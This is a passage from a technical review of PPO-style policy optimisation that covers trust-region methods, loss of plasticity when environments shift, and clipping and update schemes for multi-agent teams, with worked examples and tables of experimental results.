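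In practice, the narrow range may restrict updates less than this. Beukman and colleagues note that once a single gradient step can carry a ratio past the limit, narrowing the range further has little effect. The schedule is most restrictive when the learning rate also falls to zero, as in the original Atari settings. Cutler and colleagues find that shrinking the step size helps when the minimum moves little relative to the noise, but their schedule shrinks it towards the best size for the expected movement, which is zero only if the minimum never moves. By that reasoning, the exponential schedule is the safer of the two when conditions could shift late in training.

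### A penalty that fades with distance

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Local Guidance, Global Impact*, argue that a penalty that keeps growing with distance can prevent a necessary change of behaviour. They first trained PPO on three levels of StarPilot, a Procgen game. PPO could learn each level separately, but its performance collapsed when it trained on them in sequence. Neither a wider clip range nor one that widened during training prevented the collapse. After switching levels, the policy changed a great deal without improving steadily, much like the thrashing policies on a plateau. Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the direction of the updates, not to a limit on their size.

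Their method, Gaussian Trust Region Policy Optimization (GTR), keeps the clip and subtracts a penalty:

(η/2) × ( 1 − exp(−(r − 1)²) )

Here η is the strength of the penalty. The penalty never exceeds η/2, and its pull towards a ratio of 1 is strongest at a ratio of about 1.7. The table compares this pull with that of a quadratic penalty like SPO's when η is 1.

| Ratio | Quadratic penalty | GTR |
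|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 1.7 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 3.0 | 2.00 | 0.04 |

The two penalties are nearly equal for small changes, but GTR does little to bring a ratio of 3 back toward 1. The clip still stops a good action's sample from raising the ratio further. The full method averages the penalty over snapshots of the policy from each epoch of the update, so the anchor moves with the policy.

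GTR did better than PPO, PPO with a KL penalty, and SPO on simulated robots that switched repeatedly between tasks such as standing, walking, running and trotting. Its peak performance was up to 25% higher, with three seeds per method. In Craftax, PPO learned to open chests before GTR did but kept mining, while GTR moved on to fighting monsters and earned the highest return. GTR also improved on GRPO in four mathematics tests with a 1.7-billion-parameter language model.

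GTR looks promising for changing tasks, but these results don't establish that the fading pull is the reason. The evidence on ordinary penalties is mixed. In one StarPilot experiment, an inverse KL penalty and a quadratic penalty both clearly improved on PPO, while in another, all four KL settings collapsed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the design rests mainly on experiments and intuition. They also tried wider clip ranges without success, which is evidence against the idea that PPO adapts badly simply because its limit is too tight.

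### Sampling where the next policy will go

Limits on policy change exist partly because the critic is unreliable in states that the new policy will visit but the old one did not. Sandhu and Parr (2026), in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling*, propose collecting data in those states before changing the policy. They call their version of PPO SV-PPO.

1. Hold a *target policy* fixed and train the critic to estimate its values.
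2. Collect the data with a second policy, and improve that policy in each round with ordinary clipped updates.
3. When the critic's estimates stop changing much, or after a set number of rounds, make the data-collecting policy the new target.

By the time of the switch, the recent data come from roughly the states that the new target will visit. Sandhu and Parr prove that

improvement ≥ [ estimated advantage − critic error − 2δ/(1 − γ) ] / (1 − γ)

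if the last change to the data-collecting policy moved no more than δ(1 − γ) of the probability in any state. The distance between the old and new targets does not appear, so a large jump can be safe. The condition is still severe. With γ = 0.99, an estimated advantage of 1 and a perfect critic, the bound guarantees an improvement only if that last change moved less than 0.00005 of the probability in every state.

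In a small grid world with four rooms, PPO's critic overestimated the value of squares that the policy rarely visited, and performance collapsed after about 80 updates. SV-PPO waited 30 rounds before its first change of target and found the best policy. Sandhu and Parr then tested two versions, one with a fixed waiting time and one that waited for the critic to settle, on 16 Atari games with five seeds and 12 Brax tasks with twelve seeds. The table gives results relative to PPO.

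| Version and tasks | Median score | KL between successive targets | KL of the last data-collecting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wait, Atari | 104% | 6.11× | 0.94× |
| Critic-based wait, Atari | 105% | 1.96× | 0.70× |
| Fixed wait, Brax | 97% | 14.89× | 1.40× |
| Critic-based wait, Brax | 100% | 1.08× | 1.05× |

On Atari, the critic-based version was significantly better than PPO on six games and significantly worse on none. Sandhu and Parr suspect it helped less on Brax because Gaussian policies make the correction for old probabilities noisy.

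On Atari, the policy that acts in the game still changed by about as much per update as in PPO. The jumps between targets were large because, with the fixed wait, each one was the sum of nine clipped updates. The method gives the critic more time to evaluate each target, but a walker on an icy floor would still have to change its gait through small updates.

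## When the environment changes during training

Suppose the walking robot finishes an update on a dry floor, the floor ices over overnight, and the entire next batch is collected on ice. PPO's safeguards compare the current policy with the previous one. The policy did not change overnight, so these comparisons show nothing unusual when the next update begins.

### What the safeguards register

| Safeguard | Reading before the first gradient step on ice | Effect |
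|---|---|---|
| Clipping | all ratios are 1 | none |
| KL penalty | divergence is 0 | β stays at its dry-floor value |
| Early stopping | divergence is 0 | the epochs go ahead |
| KL-driven learning rate | divergence of the last dry-floor update | the rate still suits the dry floor |
| Annealed learning rate | none, only the clock | the rate keeps falling |

The readings may well stay normal until the end of the update, because most programs normalise the advantages. If frequent falls raise the typical size of an advantage from 2.5 to 25, it is still about 1 on either floor after the program divides by the standard deviation. The update therefore moves the policy about as far as it did the day before. Normalising prevents a sudden jump in the policy gradient passed to Adam, but it also keeps the update at its usual size even if its direction is wrong.

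The direction can be wrong because the critic learned its values on the dry floor. In one posture, for example, the policy pushes hard or eases off with equal probability. On the dry floor, the critic values this posture at 50, the posture after a push at 52 and the posture after easing off at 47.5. Pushing earns an immediate reward of 1, and easing off earns 0.5. On ice, neither action earns an immediate reward, and the true values are only 10 for the starting posture, 5.2 after a push and 15 after easing off, because a hard push now leads to a slide. The table gives the one-step advantage estimates.

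| | Hard push | Ease off |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate on the dry floor | +2.48 | −2.48 |
| Estimate on ice, with the old critic | +1.48 | −2.98 |
| The same estimate after normalisation | +1 | −1 |
| True advantage on ice | −4.85 | +4.85 |

The update therefore makes the harmful push more likely, at full strength, while the ratios and the KL divergence stay within their usual limits.

PPO normally estimates advantages with λ = 0.95 instead of using the one-step estimate, which helps if the consequences arrive soon. If the push leads to a fall five steps later, where the critic's value drops from 50 to 0, the fall adds about −37 to the push's advantage and corrects its sign. A fall 60 steps later adds only about −1.3, too little to correct the sign.

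The critic's gradient does jump, since normalising the advantages does not affect the critic's loss. This can slow the policy's learning in programs that cap the combined gradient of both networks. Suppose each network's gradient has a length of 0.3 on the dry floor and the cap is 0.5. The combined length is 0.42, so the cap has no effect. If the critic's gradient grows to 3 on ice, the program scales both gradients down to a sixth of their length. Adam's average of squared gradients takes hundreds of updates to adjust, and until then the policy takes smaller steps than before.

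### What the TRPO bound leaves out

The TRPO bound compares two policies in one environment. When the floor changes as well, the total change in return has two parts:

J_ice(new) − J_dry(old) = [ J_ice(new) − J_ice(old) ] + [ J_ice(old) − J_dry(old) ]

The bound applies only to the first bracket, the effect of the update. The second bracket is the loss that the ice causes before any training on it. If the old gait earned 50 on the dry floor and earns 10 on ice, that loss is 40. An update guaranteed not to lower the return then ensures only that the return on ice will be at least 10.

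Even the first bracketed term requires the old policy's advantages to be held fixed. When critic errors are as large as those in the table, a small KL divergence only limits how much one update can worsen the policy.

### Bad updates, slow recovery and plasticity loss

A policy that does badly after a shift may have any of three problems. A *bad update* makes the policy worse on the new floor than it would have been with no training. *Slow recovery* means that training improves the policy too slowly, perhaps because a limit is tight or the learning rate has almost reached zero. *Plasticity loss* means that the network itself has become harder to train.

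Two comparison runs can distinguish these problems. The first runs the old policy on ice without further training. If the policy that keeps training performs worse than this, the updates are doing harm. The second trains a new network from scratch on ice. If the old network reaches the same performance but takes longer, its recovery was slow. If it levels off lower with the same data and settings, it has probably lost plasticity. The usual safeguards mainly address harmful updates and can slow recovery.

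Rosseau, Müller and Nowé (2026), in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry*, give a formal measure. They define *excess loss* as the gap between a network's current loss on a task and the lowest loss that its architecture could reach. Plasticity is then the expected value, over possible tasks, of

1 − (excess loss after training) / (excess loss before training)

for a fixed training budget. A network that cuts its excess loss from 40 to 10 scores 0.75, and one that gets only to 30 scores 0.25. Because the budget is fixed, the measure counts slow learning as a loss of plasticity too.

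The effect also depends on which part of the environment changes. If the reward rule changes, the robot still moves as before, so the next batch contains familiar states with outdated value estimates. If the floor changes, familiar actions lead to unfamiliar states. If the order of the sensor inputs changes, the policy may act quite differently in the same posture, even though its weights are the same and its KL divergence from the previous policy is zero.

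### An ant on changing friction

The best-known experiment on PPO when conditions change comes from *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. A simulated four-legged ant learns to move forwards, and the friction between its feet and the floor changes every 2 million time steps. Each new coefficient of friction is drawn from between 0.02 and 2.00, and half of the draws fall below 0.2. The ant gets no signal that the friction has changed. The experiment includes 100 runs of each method.

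Standard PPO performed well until the first change and then did worse and worse. A version with both of Adam's decay rates set to 0.99 did much better, but it also declined over successive changes. Performance largely held up when that version was combined with either L2 regularisation or a weaker form of L2 plus *continual backpropagation*. L2 regularisation pulls every weight towards zero, and continual backpropagation keeps replacing a few of the least-used units in the network. Each new unit starts with random input weights, and its output weights are set to zero so that it does not disturb what the network already computes. At this experiment's replacement rate, a layer of 256 units replaces about one unit every 39 gradient steps.

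L2 regularisation alone prevented the decline only when it was strong enough to keep the weights very small, and the ant's gait then stayed mediocre.

Standard PPO also failed when friction stayed constant. In a second experiment, with 30 runs per method, it improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant was failing in every episode. PPO also declined on the Hopper and Walker robots when training ran for up to 100 million steps, whereas typical experiments stop at 3 million. The ant's poor results after a change in friction therefore reflect both the change and a decline that long training causes anyway.

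Some of the harm probably came from overly large updates. The largest weight change in a single update was consistently much greater with standard Adam than with equal decay rates. But equal decay rates only reduced the failure under changing friction, so large updates do not seem to explain all of the harm.

Tight limits on policy updates are an unlikely cause. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier preprint of the work, lists clipping at 0.2 but no KL limit. It also lists a batch size of 4,096, which would give about 488 updates between changes of friction. Even if each update had a KL limit of 0.01, the mean of a Gaussian policy could move by 69 standard deviations in that time.

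### The width of the action distribution

*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ant experiment with 100 seeds and recorded σ, the standard deviation of the policy's actions. In standard PPO, σ shrank towards zero as the reward collapsed. σ stayed much larger with L2 regularisation, whether used alone or combined with continual backpropagation.

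A small σ makes the policy harder to train. For a Gaussian policy,

∇ log π(a|s) = (1/σ) × Jᵀξ

where J describes how the mean action depends on the network's weights, and ξ is the sampled action's distance from the mean in standard deviations. Grieco and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average gradient grows at least in proportion to 1/σ. They also show that the sharpness of the objective, which measures how quickly the gradient changes in the steepest direction, grows in proportion to 1/σ². For plain gradient descent the largest stable learning rate is 2 divided by the sharpness, so halving σ cuts it to a quarter. On a simulated robot arm whose σ they reset every 500 rounds of training, the measured exponents were 1.24 for the gradient and 2.20 for the sharpness.

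Grieco and colleagues then ran two tests on the ant. In the first, standard PPO followed the σ recorded from the L2 version instead of learning its own, and it did about as well as the L2 version. In the second, they evaluated the final policies without random sampling. Standard PPO and the L2 version scored the same, and continual backpropagation scored 20% lower. They conclude that the width of the action distribution can fully explain why such remedies work. The evidence is strong for this benchmark, but the width cannot be the general explanation, because PPO also loses plasticity in games with a few discrete actions, where there is no σ.

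The other test more directly concerns limits on policy change. Grieco and colleagues let σ shrink as in standard PPO but multiplied the learning rate by σ², so the steps became smaller as the distribution narrowed. This prevented the collapse but did not restore the ant's ability to adapt. Its reward stagnated slightly above 2,000, while the other methods reached about 4,000.

A KL-driven learning rate would also fall as σ shrinks, but less sharply than the schedule in the experiment. The same shift in the mean causes more divergence when σ is small, so keeping the divergence constant requires a rate roughly proportional to σ. If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, the KL rule cuts the rate to about a tenth, while the experiment's schedule cuts it to a hundredth. A rate that low may by itself explain the stagnation, so the test does not show how well the KL rule would do.

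### A robot arm with a locked joint

Grieco and colleagues did use the KL-driven rate in another experiment, with a KL target of 0.01. They trained a seven-joint robot arm in simulation to reach target positions, locked its first joint, and continued training for 500 rounds. In one condition, they reset σ to its initial value of 1.0 when they locked the joint. In the other three, they did not reset σ and varied the strength of an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random. Each condition had 30 seeds.

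With the reset, the policy solved the new task within 100 rounds, or about 10 million time steps. Among policies trained without the reset, those with a stronger entropy bonus adapted better. Grieco and colleagues also tested the median policy from each condition on a real robot arm with 50 targets. The score, which combines errors in position and orientation, averaged 0.045 with the reset and between −0.009 and −0.013 without it.

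Clipping and the KL-driven rate together were not enough for quick adaptation. All four conditions used both, so the comparison does not show whether either one helped.

The KL target may have contributed to the difference. At a divergence of 0.01 per update, moving one joint's mean by one unit takes at least 8 updates when σ is 1, but 71 when σ is 0.1. Resetting σ therefore makes the same KL target much less restrictive. The reset is also a very large change to the policy. If σ had shrunk to 0.1, returning it to 1.0 would give a divergence of 1.8 per joint, or about 12.7 for all seven, which is more than a thousand times the target. The rule never measures this divergence because the program resets σ between updates.

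### Longer runs and changes to the weights

*Calibrated Partial Resets* (McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah, 2026) ran a version of the slippery ant for 400 million steps, changing the friction every 20 million steps, with 15 seeds per method. It counted a collapse when the return fell at least 8,000 below an earlier peak and stayed there for at least 4 million steps. Ordinary PPO reached a high peak early but eventually collapsed, and its average final return was below zero.

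McCutcheon and colleagues' own method had no collapses in 15 runs. It periodically moves every unit's weights a small part of the way towards fresh random values. The least useful units move the most, by up to 1.5% of the way at the default setting. McCutcheon and colleagues argue that replacing units completely, as continual backpropagation does, causes abrupt changes that can destabilise training.

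The number of collapses depends somewhat on how large a drop in return counts as one. Returns cannot fall much below −2,000, so a method that peaks at 6,000 can barely drop by 8,000. With a threshold of 4,000, the new method still had no collapses, while ordinary PPO and every method that replaced whole units collapsed in more than 40% of runs.

Larger batches delayed the collapse of ordinary PPO, which fits the earlier finding that more data per update reduces noise in how the policy changes. They also slowed the build-up of inactive units but didn't stop it. More reliable updates therefore seem to delay collapse without preventing it, at least on this task.

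Rosseau and colleagues explain why changing the learning rate cannot repair a network that has lost plasticity. A gradient step changes some combinations of the network's outputs quickly and others slowly. The learning rate has to be low enough to keep the fastest combination stable, so if the fastest responds 100 times as strongly as the slowest, each step makes only 1% as much progress on the slowest as on the fastest. A new task may depend on the slow combinations. Lowering the rate slows all combinations equally, and raising it makes the fast ones unstable.

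Rosseau and colleagues' optimiser, AdamO, adds an adjustment to Adam that discourages each layer from amplifying some signals and shrinking others. They report that their methods consistently matched or outperformed earlier ones on supervised and reinforcement learning benchmarks designed to cause plasticity loss. AdamO's adjustment acts on the weights, so it does not replace a limit on policy change.

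McCutcheon and colleagues also tested their resets on a sequence of MinAtar games. Their method finished with a score of 52.3 and ordinary Adam with 1.9. The test had only five seeds and two changes of game, and scores varied widely. It also used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses old experience and has no PPO-style clipping, so it provides no evidence about PPO's safeguards.

### Shuffled, replaced and added mazes

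Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated several kinds of shift in a small maze game. The player collects blue jewels, avoids red ones and has four possible moves. Training lasts ten rounds, starts with 100 mazes, and changes between rounds in one of three ways:

- *Permute* shuffles the inputs, so that the same maze produces a different pattern of numbers.
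- *Window* replaces all 100 mazes with new ones of the same kind.
- *Expand* adds 100 new mazes to those already in use.

They compared a network that kept its weights from round to round with one that started afresh each time. When the inputs were shuffled or the mazes were replaced, the network that kept its weights got steadily worse and fell behind the fresh one. When mazes were added, earlier learning helped it on the training mazes, but it did worse on mazes it had not encountered. The result for replaced mazes is surprising because the new mazes come from the same distribution as the old ones, so earlier practice might be expected to help.

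The experiments used five seeds per condition. Juliani and Ash found no sign of policy collapse in longer preliminary runs without a shift, so they attribute the later decline to plasticity loss. This makes the maze results easier to interpret than the ant results, because the ant's training fails even when friction is constant.

| Remedy | How it works | Result in the maze game |
|---|---|---|
| Soft shrink and perturb | shrinks all weights slightly after each gradient step and adds a little fresh random weight | helped with all three changes |
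| Regenerative regularisation | penalises distance from the initial weights | helped with all three changes |
| L2 regularisation | penalises large weights | helped with all three changes |
| Layer normalisation | rescales the signals within each layer | restored training scores, but not always scores on new mazes |
| ReDo | resets inactive units | helped less, and did worse than no remedy with added mazes |
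| CReLU | keeps a gradient flowing through every unit | helped with replaced and added mazes only |
| Final-layer reset | replaces the last layer between rounds | did not solve the problem in any of the three |
| Plasticity injection | freezes the last layer and adds a new one | did worse than no remedy with all three |

Soft shrink and perturb combined with layer normalisation did best overall. The ranking was similar in CoinRun, a procedurally generated platform game. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where new rooms appear as the player explores, soft shrink and perturb raised the reward over 20 runs, as did regenerative regularisation.

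The successful remedies pull the weights back towards the distribution they had before training. PPO's safeguards instead keep the policy close to its most recent version, which may already be hard to train. Juliani and Ash also found that plasticity loss correlated with the overall size of the weights and the number of inactive units, but not with the size of the weight change between updates. This is weak evidence that smaller updates would not prevent plasticity loss, since it is only correlational and concerns changes in weights, not in action probabilities.

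### Gradual changes in body mass

Friction that changes every few million steps shifts abruptly, but real floors and motors often wear gradually. Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) argue in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* that gradual drift calls for different remedies than abrupt shifts. They changed the body mass of four simulated robots every ten episodes, following a noisy wave, so the mass rose and fell and often returned to earlier values.

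Under this drift, methods that protect earlier learning did better than methods that reset parts of the network. One protective method penalises changes to weights that mattered earlier. Another, synaptic consolidation, links the weights to a chain of slower-moving copies that pull them back towards older values. Continual backpropagation, which had worked well for the ant, did worse than both on a simulated humanoid.

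Chua and colleagues obtained the best results by applying consolidation to *successor features*, which predict the features of the environment the robot will encounter, counting later ones less. A separate set of weights converts these predictions into expected reward. The predictions still have to adapt when the robot's mass changes, but copies updated at different speeds can capture different parts of the change.

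Protecting old knowledge may have worked so well partly because that knowledge is still useful when earlier conditions return. The result suggests that limiting change could help under gradual drift, even if it hinders recovery from an abrupt shift. However, these limits act on weights over long periods, and the comparison methods build on TD3, an algorithm that learns action values from stored experience. Chua and colleagues therefore did not directly test clipping or a KL limit between successive policies.

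### KL safeguards remain untested

The PPO experiments above nearly all relied on clipping alone. The table shows the settings they list.

| Experiment | Clip range | Epochs | Learning rate | KL safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* | 0.2 | 10 | 0.0001 | none listed |
| Ant, Grieco and colleagues | 0.2 | 10 | 0.0001, reduced with σ in one test | none listed |
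| Locked joint, Grieco and colleagues | 0.2 | 8 | starts at 0.001 | learning rate driven by a target KL of 0.01 |
| Ant, McCutcheon and colleagues | 0.2 | 4 | 0.001 | none listed |
| Mazes and CoinRun, Juliani and Ash | 0.2 | 3 | 0.0005 | none listed |

Other benchmarks use similar settings. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) also runs PPO on the slippery ant, with a clip range of 0.2 and learning-rate annealing off by default. *Plasticine* (2025), a benchmark of remedies for plasticity loss, lists a gradient cap of 0.5 for its changing control tasks but no target KL.

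None of these studies isolates the effect of a KL safeguard when the environment changes. The failures of standard PPO show that clipping does not prevent a long decline, but they don't show whether stopping updates early or adjusting the learning rate based on KL would have worked better. The closest evidence on KL penalties comes from the game-level experiments of Liu and colleagues, where results were mixed.

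A direct test would run the slippery ant with and without a KL stop, tuning the learning rate separately for each. It would also need a run with constant friction, to separate the response to the shift from the decline that occurs without it. A KL stop could plausibly prevent some of the very large updates that standard Adam produced. It seems less likely to keep σ from shrinking or units from becoming inactive, because both can happen through many small updates.

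### Detecting the change

A program that could detect a shift could widen the policy's action distribution, raise an annealed learning rate or give the critic extra training. The locked-joint experiment shows how much a well-timed response can achieve, but the researchers knew when the joint locked. Juliani and Ash point out that this information is often unavailable in practice, so they favour remedies that act at every gradient step.

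The critic's errors can show that the environment has changed. In a settled run, the one-step estimates average close to zero before normalisation. In the two-action example, the ice lowers their average to −0.75. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 2.5, the average of 2,048 independent estimates has a standard error of about 0.055, so the drop would be unmistakable. But neighbouring time steps are far from independent. If the batch carries only as much information as 50 independent samples, the standard error is 0.35 and the drop is barely distinguishable from noise.

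A bad update can also cause such a drop by taking the robot into states where the critic is inaccurate. If the return falls sharply after an update with a very small KL divergence, the environment is the more likely cause. A surer check is to periodically run a saved policy with frozen weights, since a lasting change in its return must come from the environment. This requires extra experience, which matters more on a physical robot than in a simulator.

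Gradual drift is harder to handle this way. Chua and colleagues note that continuous change has no clear boundary to detect. The critic may also follow the drift closely enough that its average error stays near zero.

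## When several agents learn at once

When several agents learn in the same environment, much of the shift that each one faces comes from the others' updates. Suppose two walking robots carry a beam between them. If an update makes the front robot walk faster, the rear robot's usual step now tilts the beam, as though the physics had changed. Limiting the change in the front robot's policy also limits this shift in the rear robot's environment. Small updates to every agent can therefore reduce the non-stationarity itself, which they can't do when the shift has an outside cause, such as a floor icing over.

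### Two good updates can combine badly

*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of updates that clash. Two agents each draw a number from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and both receive the product of the two numbers as their reward. The means start at −0.25 and 0.25. Each agent may change its policy by a KL divergence of up to 0.5, which lets its mean move by up to 1.

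| Update | Means afterwards | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.25 and 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Agent 1 only | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Agent 2 only | −0.25 and −0.75 | 0.19 |
| Both at once | 0.75 and −0.75 | −0.56 |
| Agent 1, then agent 2 in response | 0.75 and 1.25 | 0.94 |

Either update alone raises the reward, but together they make it much worse. With a KL limit of 0.01, however, each mean moves by only 0.14, and updating both at once raises the expected reward to −0.01. In this game, simultaneous updates lower the reward only when each agent's KL divergence exceeds 0.125.

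### How individual limits compound

If the agents choose their actions independently, the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual action probabilities. The joint ratio is therefore the product of the individual ratios, and the joint KL divergence is the sum of the individual KL divergences.

| Agents | Joint ratio if all are at 1.2 | Joint ratio if all are at 0.8 | Joint KL if each is 0.01 |
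|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 27 | 137 | 0.002 | 0.27 |

These joint ratios are extreme cases, because usually some agents' ratios are above 1 and others are below it. *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio* (Zhao and Li, 2026) gives the typical spread: if each agent's ratio has variance v, the joint ratio of n agents has variance (1 + v)ⁿ − 1. With a standard deviation of 0.2 per agent, the joint ratio has a standard deviation of 0.69 for ten agents and 1.4 for 27.

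### MAPPO's clip range and epochs

*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known tests of PPO's settings for teams of agents. Its method, MAPPO, gives each agent a policy that uses only its own observations, plus a critic that also receives global information during training. A simpler version, IPPO, gives the critic only local observations. In most tasks, all the agents share one set of network weights. On most of the tasks, MAPPO matched or beat established methods that learn action values. The tasks included StarCraft battles with 2 to 27 allied units, simulated football and the card game Hanabi.

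| Setting | Result in StarCraft | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs: 5, 10 or 15 | 15 consistently led to a worse policy, especially on two very hard maps | at most 10 on hard tasks, 15 on easy ones |
| Minibatches per epoch: 1, 2 or 4 | 1 was best on 22 of 23 maps, and 4 solved none of the selected maps | avoid splitting the batch |
| Clip range: 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.05 was slower on some maps but reliably reached good results, while 0.2 and above often did worse | below 0.2 |

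With ten epochs and an undivided batch, an update has ten gradient steps, compared with 320 in the earlier single-robot example. On the two simplest tasks in a separate set of particle games, the number of epochs did not affect the final result, but 15 epochs led to faster learning.

Yu and colleagues hypothesize that fewer epochs and a narrower clip range help by limiting how much the agents' policies change, which makes the environment more stable for each agent. The data fit this explanation but don't establish it. Yu and colleagues did not measure how much the environment shifted for each agent, and Dossa and colleagues, and later Mustafaoglu and colleagues, found that too many epochs also hurt single robots. The clip range in Yu and colleagues' test also applied to the critic's predictions, so the test changed two limits at once. Splitting a batch likewise changes two things, because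 it adds gradient steps and makes each one noisier.

A cleaner test would train one agent among teammates with frozen policies. If non-stationarity is the cause, that agent should tolerate more epochs and a wider clip range than it does when its teammates are also learning.

### A trust region for the whole team

In *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (2022), Sun, Devlin and colleagues, some of whom also developed ESPO, tried to explain why clipping each agent separately works. The TRPO bound assumes a fixed environment, so it does not apply to an agent whose teammates are also learning. They divided the change in an agent's environment into parts, one for each agent's update, including its own. Limiting every update therefore limits the total change.

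Let α be the total variation between each agent's old and new policies, averaged over states and added up over all N agents. For any agent k, they prove

J(new_k) − J(old_k) ≥ [ sum of the N surrogate gains − 2NγA_max × α / (1 − γ) ] / (1 − γ)

To keep α below a total budget δ, they give each agent a budget of δ/N. They also prove that an agent's total variation is at most ε if all its ratios lie between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε. The clip range should therefore be proportional to 1/N. A total budget of 0.5 allows a clip range of 0.1 for five agents, 0.05 for ten and about 0.019 for 27.

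The proof assumes that the agents share a reward, that their local states together form the full state, and that the advantages stay within a fixed limit however the teammates change. It also requires samples from a series of hypothetical teams in which one agent has updated, then two, and so on. In practice, samples come only from the old team, so the estimates are biased. The ratios must also stay in range, which clipping does not ensure. On a StarCraft map with five agents, some ratios exceeded 1.2 with ε = 0.1 and reached 1.6 with ε = 0.3.

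Even when these assumptions hold, the bound cannot guarantee improvement at normal discount factors. The surrogate gains total at most 2A_max × α, and the penalty is Nγ/(1 − γ) times that maximum. With five agents and γ = 0.99, the penalty is 495 times the largest possible gain. A smaller α does not help, because the maximum gain and the penalty both shrink in proportion to α, whereas the TRPO penalty shrinks with the square of the policy change. The theory gives a reason to divide a budget among the agents but no way to determine its size.

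The experiments support narrower clip ranges for larger teams. With ε fixed at 0.1, the total policy change grew almost in proportion to the number of agents. An ε of 0.1 gave the best returns on four StarCraft maps, while 0.5 and 1.0 led to early plateaus, especially with 10 or 27 agents. Sun and colleagues recommend values such as 0.03 to 0.08 for those large teams. On maps with five and eight agents, 0.01 could make updates too small to improve the policy much. These results do not confirm the exact 1/N rule, and Sun and colleagues themselves used 0.1 for a team of ten in another comparison.

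Sun and colleagues found that clipping the joint ratio worked better than clipping each agent's ratio, even with 27 agents. But they used the same ε for both, which makes joint clipping much stricter. The joint ratio is the product of the agents' ratios, so if ten agents all raise theirs equally, a joint limit of 1.1 lets each reach only about 1.01. Joint clipping may therefore have worked better because its updates were smaller.

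### Updating one agent at a time

Kuba and colleagues avoid clashes by having the agents take turns in a random order. Their method, HAPPO, adjusts each agent's advantages for the updates that earlier agents have already made:

M = (product of the earlier agents' ratios) × Â

The agent then uses the ordinary clipped objective with M in place of Â. If two earlier agents both have ratios of 1.2, an advantage of 2.5 becomes 3.6, and if both ratios are 0.8, it becomes 1.6. The third agent therefore learns more from joint actions that its updated teammates are likely to repeat.

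The supporting theory divides the team's advantage exactly into one term per agent, with each term taking the earlier agents' actions into account. This gives

J(new) ≥ J(old) + Σ over agents [ surrogate gain − C × max KL(old, new) ]

where C is the constant from the TRPO bound. As with that bound, the return never falls if each agent maximises its own term. Over time, the policies approach a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can improve the result by changing alone, though a coordinated change might still do better. HAPPO replaces the penalty with clipping, so this guarantee does not cover it. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later showed that HAPPO's clipped objective fits a more general framework with theoretical guarantees of its own.

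On three StarCraft maps, HAPPO and MAPPO both reached a 100% win rate. HAPPO did better on robots whose limbs act as separate agents. But the MAPPO runs used one network for all the limbs, while HAPPO gave each limb its own, so the order of updates may not explain the whole gain. Sharing weights can help or hurt performance a lot. Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO won 91% of battles on one hard StarCraft map with shared weights and 13% with separate ones.

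Updating agents one at a time also brings back the compounding problem. With ten agents, the last one multiplies its advantages by the ratios of the nine before it. That product is 5.2 if all nine ratios are 1.2, and 0.13 if they are all 0.8. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) reports that the product quickly becomes noisy for later agents. Its method clips both the product and the agent's own ratio.

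### Tests on larger teams

Zhao and Li tested compounding in four artificial games. With a team-wide advantage, using the joint ratio multiplies the effective step size by the number of agents, so they matched the step sizes to isolate the effect of the extra variance. At an ordinary learning rate, joint and individual ratios gave the same returns with up to 160 agents, and joint ratios did 4–8% worse with 320. They then raised the learning rate fiftyfold and used smaller batches. For the largest teams, the share of joint ratios outside the clip range rose to 20–45%, and returns fell in two of the four games. The individual ratios all stayed within the range. Joint ratios can therefore work for large teams, provided each agent's update is small enough.

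Small updates could not prevent a failure in a traffic simulation with 196 signals. Each signal had its own clipped ratio, and Zhao and Li varied which signals' rewards counted towards its advantage. The table shows averages over three seeds.

| Rewards in the advantage | Team return | Average queue | Average wait | Clip fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The signal's own | 1,653 | 6.8 | 298 s | 0.014 |
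| Signals up to one junction away | 1,664 | 6.7 | 276 s | 0.016 |
| Signals up to two junctions away | 1,664 | 6.5 | 259 s | 0.016 |
| All 196 signals, as in MAPPO | 1,068 | 15.6 | 969 s | 0.000 |

With the team-wide advantage, the return stayed near its starting level. If the rewards are equally noisy and independent, the sum of 196 rewards has 14 times as much noise as one reward, so the effect of a single signal's action is hard to detect. The policy was failing to learn even though its clip fraction was zero, which might be mistaken for a sign of stable training. A narrower clip range would not have made the advantages more informative.

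Wijesundara, Baisero and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Ratio-Based Trust Regions for Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also blame noisy team advantages. If a teammate tries something unusual and the team does badly, a useful action by another agent can get a large negative advantage. Across 47 cooperative tasks, they compared MAPPO, a team version of SPO and their own method, MARS, which uses the penalty

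r + 1/r − 2

When the probability ratio r is 0.01, MARS's penalty is 98 and SPO's, (r − 1)², is 0.98, before either method applies its own coefficient. MARS therefore strongly discourages updates that make an action almost impossible.

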